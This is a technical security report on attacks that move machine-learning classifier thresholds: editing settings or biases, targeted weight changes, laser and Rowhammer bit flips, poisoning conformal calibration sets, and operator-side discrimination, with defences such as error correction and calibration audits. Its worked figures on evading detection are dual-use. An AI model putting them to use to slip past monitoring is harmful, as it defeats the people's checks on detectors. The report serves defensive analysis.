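One system can appear in several rows. The scanner belongs in at least three, because its threshold is a calibration quantile stored in a settings file and its score contains a bias. Locking the settings file does not protect the folder of released attachments. The delay also matters to an investigator, because a contaminated calibration set may take effect weeks after the attacker added the files.

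### Matching the inventory to published guidance

RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a guidance page from the US research organisation, covers attackers who alter a model's weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. It lists four ways they can gain access: compromised supply-chain components, insiders, unauthorised access through stolen credentials or weak isolation, and tampering while a model is being built or packaged. All four apply to the first two rows of the table. RAND rates the consequences as high and the difficulty as moderate, because the attacker needs some knowledge of how organisations develop and deploy models. That difficulty rating is probably too high for a threshold in a readable settings file once the attacker is inside the system, since changing one labelled number takes much less skill than hiding a malicious function in a network's weights. RAND's list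 is of little help with the other rows, where the attacker may be an ordinary user.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE (2026), covers more of them. Each technique has a label for the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

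| What fixes the cut-off | Closest ATLAS entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Output bias | Poison AI Model, which includes direct changes to weights | Demonstrated |
| An extra step that changes the score after the model computes it | Modify AI Model Architecture, which includes added post-processing | Demonstrated |
| Calibration scores, update rule or model of normal traffic | Training Data Poisoning, which includes false labels and manipulated feedback | Realized |
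| A person who tunes the threshold | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data, which wastes analysts' time on extra detections | Feasible |

None of these entries mentions a decision threshold, and each label applies to its entry as a whole. The "Realized" label on training-data poisoning therefore doesn't mean that anyone has poisoned a calibration set in a real attack. For the settings file, MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* describes edits that weaken security controls, but it covers AI agents, not classifiers.

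A closer match from outside machine learning is MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* (2020), part of a separate catalogue for industrial control systems. It explicitly names alarm thresholds and recommends that only designated administrators or engineers be able to change them. It also records two real cases. In the Maroochy water breach, the attacker disabled alarms at four pumping stations, and in a 2026 campaign against water systems, the group CyberAv3ngers manipulated shutdown and alarm logic. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory* warns that attackers with this kind of access could let a plant enter an unsafe condition without alerting its operators. In both cases the attackers tampered with the alarm function itself, and there is no record of them changing a threshold value.

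### When a threshold attack is worth the trouble

Someone who can rewrite a detector's settings can usually do something simpler than change its threshold. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than 120 examples of groups and malicious programs that interfere with security software, and none mentions a detection threshold. Most stop the software or add exclusions, which are instructions not to scan certain files. For instance, the BlackByte ransomware excludes files with the extensions .JS and .EXE from Microsoft Defender's scans, and the Raspberry Robin malware can exclude the entire main drive.

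Tamper protection in Defender prevents changes to Defender's settings but doesn't stop an attacker from adding exclusions, according to *Detect Attempts to Modify or Disable Defender from the Command Line* (2025), guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An inventory should therefore include any list that lets an input skip the comparison with the threshold.

The absence of threshold changes from MITRE's examples is weak evidence that attackers don't make them, because investigators are more likely to notice a stopped process than a slightly different number. This is also the main reason an attacker with full access would change the threshold instead of stopping the scanner. MITRE advises defenders to check that every machine's security software is still reporting and that nobody has added unexpected exclusions, but a scanner with a raised threshold passes both checks.

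Even a modest change can help an attacker. Raising the example scanner's threshold from 2.33 to 2.8 increases the miss rate from 4.7% to 11.5%, while the number of files flagged per day falls only from 1,042 to 908. A malware author who sends variants of one file until one gets through would then need about 9 attempts on average instead of 21, assuming each variant's score is an independent draw from the curve for harmful files.

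Limited access is the more common reason to expect a threshold attack. A customer who can add calibration files but cannot log in to the server can't kill a process or edit an exclusion list. An attacker may also want to affect many decisions at once, for example to get a fraud ring's transactions approved or to make a competitor's filter block the competitor's customers.

### Whether good system design is enough

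Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies can manage attacks on their models through the design of the surrounding system. Robust models, which are trained to resist altered inputs, cost more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Their cost model compares the two options. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on altered inputs only as often as on others. If all errors cost the same, the two options break even when

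$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z,$$

which simplifies to $z = pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before its training cost.

The case against robust training is even stronger for threshold attacks. Robust training doesn't protect the threshold, so the term for successful attacks is the same for the robust and standard models and cancels when they are compared. Any loss of accuracy then makes the robust model the worse choice.

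The rest of the model applies less well to threshold changes, because $p$ counts altered inputs. A single change that raises the example scanner's threshold to 4.0 lets through another 453 harmful files a day, or 4.5% of all decisions. The quantity to estimate is the chance that someone changes the threshold, multiplied by the total harm from wrong decisions until somebody restores it.

Raff and colleagues also rate the probability of poisoning as close to zero, based on their own judgement. One of their reasons is that an attacker who has to modify a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. But changing a threshold may take very little data. In the calibration example with 999 files and a 1% target, if an attacker adds ten files that score above all the others, the new threshold is the 1,000th of 1,009 scores, which is the lowest of the attacker's ten.

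Their eight case studies do not settle the matter either. They found no poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the system, but they had left out incidents that relied on human effort alone, including Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from live Twitter messages until users taught it to produce racist ones. That omission matters for a threshold that adjusts to user feedback, because people could attack it by filing false reports by hand.

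Several of their proposed safeguards do suit thresholds. They recommend cryptographically signing each training example together with its label, so that later tampering invalidates the signature. Signing a calibration set this way would expose changes to stored examples, but a crafted file that enters through the normal process would still get a valid signature. Because signing limits the attacker to new data, the defender can roll back to an older set. Random audits of decisions against carefully checked labels would catch a moved threshold as well as altered inputs, provided the sample is large enough. They also say that human review of new data and model updates would have made the attack on Tay much less likely to succeed, and the same review could cover each recalibration.

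Other proposed defenses add rows to the inventory. Raff and colleagues propose a "dynamic threshold" as one remedy for a printed patch that hides its wearer from face recognition. They also recommend regular retraining because it makes an attacker's knowledge outdated. Both measures may help against altered inputs, but a threshold that adjusts itself needs data to adjust to, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to supply false examples. An operator who adopts either measure should trace where the new data comes from.

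Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for the highest-risk uses at governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They expect attacks on models to eventually become attackers' easiest option as companies improve their ordinary security.

### Whether a secret threshold protects

A threshold shipped inside a product doesn't stay secret for long. Raff and colleagues discuss the antivirus product Cylance, which kept a whitelist to avoid false alarms. An attacker could reverse engineer the whitelist from the product and get malicious files past the scanner by inserting strings from the whitelist.

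If the classifier runs on a remote server and returns scores, the threshold lies between the highest score it passes and the lowest it flags. An attacker who can produce inputs with intermediate scores can halve that gap with each query. For scores between 0 and 1, ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.001.

Hiding the scores makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues, which reconstructed models from repeated queries even when the service returned only the predicted class. It also describes a 2024 method by Carlini and colleagues that exploits a parameter in some language-model services that lets users add a bias to individual outputs. By varying the bias in a binary search, they recovered output values that the service was meant to hide. Such a parameter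 also belongs in the inventory, since users can change it, at least for their own requests.

Copying an entire model takes more work. *When Not to Classify* (2018) cites about ten thousand queries for a modest classifier and suggests that large ones may need orders of magnitude more. It also says that random probing should be easy to detect, even when an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. For deep networks that return only labels, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) says it is unresolved how much work one leading method takes in practice, because small errors in estimating the boundary misdirect the search. But, as *Security Theater* (2018) points out, an attacker who only wants to evade a classifier doesn't need an exact copy of its boundary.

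Decision trees are easier to copy exactly. A tree sorts an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with its own threshold, so it has many internal thresholds rather than one on a final score. Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *BarkBeetle*, recovered these thresholds by briefly disturbing a device's power supply, which forced the results of chosen tests and exposed the parts of the tree behind them. In simulations, their method needed 4,092 queries on a tree with 147 endpoints, compared with 11,460 for the method of Tramèr and colleagues. On a tree with nine endpoints, it needed 164 queries, compared with 169. They also induced the faults on a real circuit board, but with its built-in glitch detection switched off. The attacker needs precise control over the timing of the faults and, in this setup, physical access.

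Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, studied decision trees running in a protected area of a processor that is meant to hide them even from the machine's operator. An attacker who controls the operating system or the software that hosts virtual machines can still observe traces of which way each test in a tree went. The extraction algorithm was evaluated on ten trees, and its copies matched the originals on all the training data after 55 to 20,632 queries. The older query-only method achieved this for one tree out of ten. Withholding confidence scores can stop the older method but not this one. Sander and colleagues suggest rewriting the program so that its sequence of operations doesn't depend on the input, though this makes it somewhat slower.

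These attacks reveal thresholds without permanently changing them, so they matter mainly for the third column of the access table. How useful it is to know the threshold depends on the route used to change it. Someone editing a settings file can read the old value there, and someone adding calibration files only needs those files to score high. The exact value is most useful for a targeted attack, which moves the threshold just past one input's score. The routes that secrecy hinders least include those open to ordinary users, so an assessor should assume that the attacker knows the threshold and judge the system by who can change it.

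## Attackers who can write to the model or its settings

An attacker with write access can edit the threshold or the output bias without training data or queries. But either edit applies to every input, so an attacker who wants to get one item past the classifier also lets others through.

### What it costs to pass one file

The malware scanner from the earlier examples checks 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful files a day with a threshold of 2.33. An attacker who wants it to pass one particular file can raise the threshold just above that file's score.

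| Score of the attacker's file | New threshold | Harmful files passed per day | Harmless files blocked per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.33 | 47 | 89 | 98.6% |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 81 | 42 | 98.8% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 309 | 2 | 96.9% |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 579 | fewer than 1 | 94.2% |

When the attacker's file is borderline, the attack raises the scanner's accuracy, because the scanner misses 34 more harmful files but blocks 47 fewer harmless ones. Someone who reviews only the accuracy would think the new setting was an improvement. When the file is blatant, the scanner lets through more than half of all malware, which somebody will probably notice, so the attacker has a reason to change the weights instead.

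### Changing the weights to pass chosen messages

Changing the weights of a linear classifier by a vector $v$ changes the score of an input $x$ by $v \cdot x$. (The bias counts here as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.) To lower the score of a target $x_0$ by $m$, the smallest possible change is

$$v = -m\,\frac{x_0}{\|x_0\|^2},$$

and it lowers the score of any other input $x$ by

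$$m\,\frac{x_0 \cdot x}{\|x_0\|^2}.$$

In a spam filter whose features record whether each word is present, $x_0 \cdot x$ is the number of words the two messages share, plus one for the constant feature. If the target contains 49 different words and another message shares nine of them, the other message's score falls by $10m/50$, or $m/5$. Lowering the bias would have reduced it by the full $m$.

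Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested an attack that works this way. Their attacker has access to the server where a customer's model is trained and stored, either as an insider or by breaking in. The attacker picks a set of target messages $D_A$ and a wanted label $c_i$ for each, then searches for new weights that minimise

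$$-\sum_{x_i \in D_A} \log p(c_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \alpha\,\|W_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{new}}\|^2.$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the wanted labels, and the second penalises distance from the original weights. The search uses gradient descent, taking many small steps in the direction that reduces the total fastest. It stops once every target has its wanted label. If 10,000 steps are not enough, it reduces the penalty $\alpha$ by a tenth and continues.

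On a collection of about 33,000 emails from Enron and several spam sources, the attack lowered a linear filter's accuracy by an average of 0.68 percentage points when there was one target message, or about 45 extra errors on a test set of roughly 6,600 emails. With five targets, accuracy fell by nearly 45 points. This left the filter little better than random guessing, since about half of the emails were spam.

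A neural network that recognises handwritten digits lost much less accuracy. Changing its label for one randomly chosen image to a random new one lowered its accuracy by 0.35 points, and doing so for two images lowered it by 0.39. When five images all had to get the same wrong label, the network lost between 8 and 13 points, depending on the label, and a linear classifier lost between 19 and 34. Pushing several images towards one label probably acts partly like raising that label's bias, which makes the model give that label to unrelated images too.

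Write access to the finished model made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues instead added the target messages to the training data with false labels, the attack worked in 5 of 100 trials for a single email and never worked for two to five emails.

The penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones, but it doesn't measure whether other messages still get the right decisions. The Enron result with five targets shows how poor a substitute closeness can be.

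### How many decisions a bias can redirect

Some attackers cannot write to any file but can change a stored value by disturbing the hardware. Each additional value takes more work to change, so early research looked for attacks that change as few parameters as possible. The single bias attack, which Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, changes only one. According to Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, the attacker can alter the bias of an output or of a neuron inside the network. Altering the bias of an inner neuron requires a particular type of neuron and a drastic change. Liu and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation.

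Raising one output's bias far enough to relabel the attacker's chosen image also relabels others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, set out to avoid this side effect. Their attacker has $R$ images, wants to give new labels to the first $S$ of them, and wants the rest to keep their correct labels. The attack looks for a parameter change $\delta$ that minimises

$$D(\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i \max\!\Big(\max_{j \ne y_i} Z_j(x_i) - Z_{y_i}(x_i),\; 0\Big).$$

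$y_i$ is the label the attacker wants for image $x_i$, which is the correct label for images whose classification should not change. $Z_j$ is the altered network's output for label $j$, and $c_i$ weights the image by importance. Each term in the sum is zero once the wanted label has the highest output. $D(\delta)$ measures either how many parameters change or how large the changes are.

Zhao and colleagues compared changing only biases with changing only weights in the last layer of a digit-recognition network. That layer has 10 biases and 2,000 weights.

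| Images to redirect | Biases changed | Success with biases | Weights changed | Success with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 236 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 458 | 100% |
| 4 | none found | 0% | 715 | 100% |
| 8 | none found | 0% | 1,644 | 100% |

In this comparison, changing the biases failed on four images even though no other images had to keep their labels. This can happen when the attacker's desired changes conflict. Suppose two images, a 3 and a 5, are initially classified correctly, and the attacker wants the 3 classified as a 5 and the 5 as a 3. The first change requires raising the bias of "5" relative to that of "3", and the second requires the opposite, so no pair of biases can produce both changes. Such conflicts become more likely with more images and arbitrary labels.

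Changing weights avoids these conflicts, but the attacker needs many correctly labelled images to keep the side effects small. The table gives the accuracy of the digit network and a second network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after changes to both weights and biases in the last layer.

| Images redirected | Other images held fixed | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
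|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 999 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 16 | 34 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 16 | 984 | 96.9% | 76.4% |

By comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that the earlier attacks by Liu and colleagues lowered accuracy by at least 3.86 percentage points on digits and 2.35 on photographs to change the label of one image. When Zhao and colleagues tried to cause more than about ten wrong labels with their own attack, usually only about ten succeeded.

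Keeping other decisions fixed also takes more edits. Changing the label of one digit image took 222 parameter changes when no other labels had to be preserved, and 1,026 when nine other images had to keep theirs. The difference hardly matters to an intruder who can replace the model file, since writing 2,010 numbers is no harder than writing one. But 1,026 changes are probably out of reach for an attacker who must induce a separate hardware fault for each. A hardware attacker is therefore more likely to make a crude change that affects many inputs, while an intruder with file access can make a selective one that barely affects accuracy.

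### What one flipped bit does to a threshold

A hardware fault usually flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, so the attacker cannot freely choose the new value. Programs commonly store a number such as 2.33 in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the power of two, and 23 for the fraction. The table shows how some single flips would affect the scanner.

| Bit that flips | New threshold | Miss rate | Harmless files blocked per day |
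|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 4.7% | 89 |
| Second-highest fraction bit | 2.83 | 12% | 21 |
| Highest fraction bit | 3.33 | 25% | 4 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 4.66 | 75% | fewer than 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 0 | 0.003% | 4,500 |
| Sign bit | −2.33 | practically 0 | 8,911 |

Flipping the second-highest fraction bit would suit a patient attacker, because the new threshold looks plausible but more than doubles the miss rate. The last two flips would block so many harmless files that users would complain within hours.

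An attacker with physical access can choose the bit precisely. Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at the opened chip of a small processor. By moving the beam, they could force any chosen bit of a 32-bit number to 1 as the processor read the number from flash memory, but they couldn't force a bit to 0. The fault affects only the copy being read, not the stored data, so someone who later compared the stored threshold with a trusted copy would find no difference.

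### Bit flips in shared graphics processors

Rowhammer flips bits in memory using software alone. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, in long rows of cells. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The neighbouring rows may belong to another user.

Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs). *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, Nvidia's A6000. The attacker is an ordinary user who takes turns with the victim on the same GPU, which has error correction switched off. The attacker finds a weak bit in their own memory, then frees that memory so that the victim's model is loaded into it. The researchers found eight weak bits across four memory banks.

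They tried four of these bits on five image-recognition networks that stored their weights in 16 bits. Two of the four could fall on the highest exponent bit of a weight, where a flip makes the weight enormously larger. One such flip cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two fell on fraction bits, and flipping them had almost no effect. This attack destroys a classifier's accuracy but doesn't let the attacker control its outputs, and even a brief test would reveal the damage.

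Flipping a few chosen bits does far more damage than flipping random ones. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced a network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 chosen flips out of 93 million bits, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. Bit flips can also plant a backdoor, which makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, found that a single flip is enough to do this.

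An output bias is harder to hit than an arbitrary weight, because the attacker must flip one particular bit. In the 2025 attack, the attacker could shift the victim's data in steps of 256 bytes (2,048 bits), so a weak bit can line up with a given bit of the bias only if both have the same position within such a block. If weak bits are evenly spread over the positions, eight of them give about a 0.4% chance that one lines up with the target bit.

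Those odds have since improved for attackers. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 14,311 weak bits per bank on the same model of GPU. About seven in each bank should therefore line up with any chosen bit, although not all of them would flip in the direction the attacker needs. Earlier attacks spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. The new attack accesses decoys far less often than it accesses the rows next to the victim's.

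Lin and colleagues also defeated error correction, which Nvidia had recommended as the main protection. The A6000 adds a check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three can cause a wrong repair without raising an error. With error correction on, attacks on four banks produced 94 double errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one triple error that it didn't detect. A detected double error stops all work on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and programs can use the corrupted data until then.

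In their main demonstration, the researchers corrupted the tables that record which memory each program may access, rather than a model. This gave an unprivileged program full administrator rights on the host computer. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. With those rights, an attacker can change the threshold in the settings file to any value, without finding a weak bit in the right place. For threshold attacks, gaining write access this way is probably more dangerous than flipping bits directly in a bias. Nobody in this line of work has demonstrated either method on a deployed classifier's threshold.

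Three other attacks from 2026 also used bit flips to take control of the host. Two of them work only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, is off. Schneier says in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default. The third, GPUBreach, works even when the IOMMU is on. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, Google offered $600 for the GPUBreach report, while serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000.

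The danger also depends on the hardware. Lin and colleagues got bit flips on all four of the GPU models they studied in detail, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They got none on several others, including the A10, A30, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. The 2025 attack had also failed on the A100. They say a more sophisticated access pattern might still work on these GPUs.

### Defences against memory faults

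Error correction is still worth switching on. It would have stopped the 2025 attack entirely, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in that year's tests. Against the 2026 attack, it turns most successful hits into crashes that an operator can see, which happened about once an hour on the A6000. An administrator can also watch the GPU's count of repaired errors for a sudden rise, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

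Not sharing GPU memory with other users is a stronger protection for a model. Nvidia's partitioning feature gives each user separate memory channels, and its confidential-computing mode gives one customer the whole GPU. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar say either would prevent their attack on another user's model. Neither protects against an intruder who already runs programs in the victim's partition.

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) surveys other defences that work inside the model. Some redesign the network so that single bit flips do less harm, which lowers accuracy by roughly 1 to 4 points in the examples it cites. Others check the weights for changes while the model runs, and two such systems add 9% to 10% to the computation or running time. The paper's own method inserts random dummy operations so that the attacker no longer knows where the important bits are. It estimates that less than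 0.01% of bits are critical, so a misdirected flip will rarely matter.

Most of these defences cover only the weights, and some check only the most vulnerable layers. If the threshold is a variable in the surrounding program, even a perfect check of the model file or its weights won't detect a change to the threshold. A defender who uses such a check should add the bias and the threshold to it. They take up only a few bytes, so the extra overhead should be negligible.

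An attacker could still change the code that compares the score with the threshold. A program that blocks a file when its score exceeds the threshold contains a conditional jump, an instruction that selects the next step according to the result of the comparison. On common x86 processors, the code for a conditional jump differs from the code for its opposite by a single bit. Flipping that bit would make the scanner block the files it should pass and pass the ones it should block, even though the score and threshold are both correct.

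Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a widely used mathematics library, one at a time, while running an image-recognition network. Only 85 reversals lowered its accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. Random damage to code is therefore mostly harmless too, but an attacker who knows the program can target a jump that affects the result.

### When the operator is the attacker

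The organisation that runs a classifier already has every kind of write access, so access controls do not protect the people it makes decisions about from it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid lending to certain people without openly rejecting them. The lender's model decides an application automatically only if its confidence is high enough. Other applications go to a slow, burdensome review, which many applicants will abandon.

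Raising the confidence threshold would send more of everyone's applications to review. The lender instead retrains the model to be unsure about the chosen group, using an attack called Mirage. For people outside the group, training proceeds as usual. For people inside it, training pushes the model towards a nearly even split between the possible answers, with a slight lead for the correct one. With $C$ possible answers, the correct one gets a probability of

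$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

and each of the others gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. For a loan that the applicant will either repay or not, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the lender requires a confidence of 0.8, virtually the whole group goes to review.

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an operator can get a similar effect without retraining. The operator adds neurons that raise selected outputs by a fixed amount, but only for inputs within chosen ranges, such as an age range and an income range. Everyone else's outputs stay exactly the same. In effect, the added neurons are an output bias that applies only to the chosen people, which removes the main drawback of an ordinary bias change.

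Because the correct answer keeps its slight lead, an audit that checks only accuracy will not find the attack. The table gives three of the experiments. The last column shows the gap between confidence and accuracy at the confidence level the attack moved the group to.

| Prediction and targeted group | Group's share of the data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap at the targeted confidence |
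|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| High income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |

All the experiments used public or synthetic data. They establish that the attack works but not that any institution has used it.

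#### The calibration audit

Confidential Guardian, the defence that Rabanser and colleagues propose, checks for the mismatch between confidence and accuracy that Mirage creates. The auditor takes a reference set of examples with known answers, sorts them into bins by the model's confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If the model has not been tampered with, predictions made with 60% confidence should be correct about 60% of the time. After the attack on the loan model, its confidence for the targeted applicants was about 0.6, but 94% of its predictions for them were correct. The gap for the whole bin was only 0.11, presumably because the bin also contained applicants for whom low confidence was justified.

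The lender will not want to hand over its model, and the auditor can't rely on confidence values that the lender reports. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems. It is a cryptographic procedure that lets the lender convince the auditor that the model passes the audit without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to its model, which fixes the parameters without disclosing them. It then proves that the committed model produced the confidence for each reference example, that each example is in the right bin, and that the gap in every bin is below a published limit.

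For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference example. A reference set of 10,000 would take about 70 minutes and 28 gigabytes. For the photograph model, the proof took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per example, so 10,000 examples would take more than five weeks and nearly 13 terabytes. For large models, an auditor would have to use far fewer examples or spread the work over many machines.

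A small reference set makes the attack easier to miss. The targeted borrowers make up 2.2% of the loan data, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 22 of them. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the targeted group from the reference set. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a group should therefore collect extra examples from it. An operator can also choose a larger $\varepsilon$, which makes the attack harder to detect but leaves the model's confidence on the group closer to its confidence on everyone else.

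Failing the audit does not prove dishonesty, because models can become badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the model was well calibrated before the attack and treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate. The lender must also use the committed model for real applicants. Otherwise, it could pass the audit with one model and make its decisions with another.

Passing the audit doesn't prove the operator innocent either, because the audit covers the model's confidence but not the threshold or any rule applied afterwards. A lender that raises the required confidence from 0.8 to 0.95, or sends everyone from certain postcodes to review, doesn't change any confidence value and would pass. To catch this, the proof would also have to cover the final decision, including the threshold. This should add little computation, since comparing two numbers takes far less than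 running a neural network.

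## Attackers who can contaminate the calibration data

An attacker who can only add examples to the calibration set can still move the threshold a long way, because a few of the highest scores determine the threshold when the target false-positive rate is low. The arithmetic below applies to a threshold computed from a whole batch of scores, not one that adjusts after every decision.

### Eleven files against a thousand

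Suppose the operator of the malware scanner has scores for 1,000 harmless files and wants a false-positive rate of 1%. The simplest rule is to sort the scores from low to high and use the 990th as the threshold, which leaves ten scores above it. With $n$ scores, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil 0.99n \rceil$. The attacker now contaminates the calibration data with files that score higher than any of the harmless ones.

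| Files added | Position of the threshold | Clean scores above it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990th of 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 4.7% |
| 5 | 995th of 1,005 | 5 (0.5%) | 7.7% |
| 10 | 1,000th of 1,010 | 0 | about 22% |
| 11 | 1,001st of 1,011 | 0 | the attacker's choice |

The miss rates assume the same bell curves as before, for which the highest of 1,000 clean scores is typically about 3.24. Adding five files halves the real false-positive rate to about 0.5%, and adding ten raises the threshold to the highest clean score. With eleven, the threshold is the lowest score among the attacker's files, so the attacker can raise it further by getting higher-scoring files into the set. These can be harmless programs packed in an unusual way, if the scanner gives them high scores and customers release them from quarantine.

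Lowering the threshold is far harder than raising it. Eleven very low scores don't move it, because the 1,001st of 1,011 scores is still the 990th clean one. A thousand low scores raise the false-positive rate only to 2%, and the attacker needs 99,000 low scores to choose the threshold freely.

### What split conformal prediction guarantees

The 990th score is slightly too low for a 1% target. The 1,000 calibration scores divide the number line into 1,001 gaps, and the score of a new harmless file is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eleven gaps lie above the 990th score, so the expected false-positive rate is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. Setting the threshold at the 991st score lowers the rate to 10/1,001, just under the target. This position follows from the rule at the start of the report, $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. Nine clean scores remain above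 the threshold, so the attacker needs only ten files, as in the earlier example with 999 clean ones.

Split conformal prediction applies this rule to any model. The operator trains the model on one part of the data and computes scores on another, the calibration set. For a model that chooses among labels, the score measures how badly a label fits the input, and the threshold comes from the scores of the correct labels in the calibration set. For a new input, the method returns every label that scores at or below the threshold. For a model that predicts a number, the score is the size of the error, and the method returns the interval of the prediction plus or minus the threshold. The probability that the result contains the right answer, called the coverage, is at least $1-\alpha$. The scanner is the simplest case, since it tests only the label "harmless".

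The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Files that an attacker picked for their scores violate this. Even without an attack, the real false-positive rate varies from one calibration set to another. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, gives a formula for this variation. For a scanner calibrated on 1,000 clean files, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. About 3% of clean sets give a rate of 0.5% or less, so an operator who measures 0.5% can't conclude that somebody added five files.

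### The breakdown point

Let $\delta$ be the share of calibration scores that come from the attacker. By construction, a share $\alpha$ of all scores lies above the threshold. If the attacker's scores are very high, they take up $\delta$ of that share and leave $\alpha-\delta$ for the clean ones, so the real false-positive rate is

$$\frac{\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

If the attacker's scores are very low, none of them lies above the threshold, and the rate is

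$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\delta}.$$

With a 1% target and 0.5% contamination, the attacker can therefore lower the rate to 0.503% or raise it to 1.005%. The first expression reaches zero when $\delta=\alpha$, and from there the attacker can raise the threshold without limit. The second reaches 100% only when $\delta = 1-\alpha$. A statistic's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. For a threshold with a 1% target, the breakdown point is about 1% upward and 99% downward.

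A lower false-positive target makes the threshold easier to attack. With 1,000 clean scores and the simple rule, an attacker needs to add 112 high scores to control the threshold at a 10% target, eleven at 1% and two at 0.1%. Operators usually choose very low targets where alarms take a lot of work to check, so an attacker can move the thresholds of those systems with the least data.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) prove the upward result for prediction intervals in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*. The worst-case interval length is finite when $\delta < \alpha$ and infinite when $\delta \geq \alpha$. Below this breakdown point, raising the contaminated scores past a certain finite level does no further damage. In their simulation with 5,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, the error in the interval length rose sharply as contamination neared 10%. On real data,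 shifts and noise that were not designed as attacks mostly did less harm than the worst case.

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) treats the scores as the same kind of mixture, bounds the coverage on clean inputs, and studies the average change in prediction set size. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, its bound on the threshold shift grows with the distance between clean and contaminating scores, and an attacker can make that distance as large as they like.

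Both analyses assume that the bad examples replace clean ones at random, but an attacker with write access can choose which clean examples to remove. Deleting the ten highest of the 1,000 scores leaves 990, and the new threshold is the 981st lowest. Nineteen of the original scores lie above it, so removing 1% of the data nearly doubles the false alarms. Adding ten low scores instead would have left the threshold unchanged.

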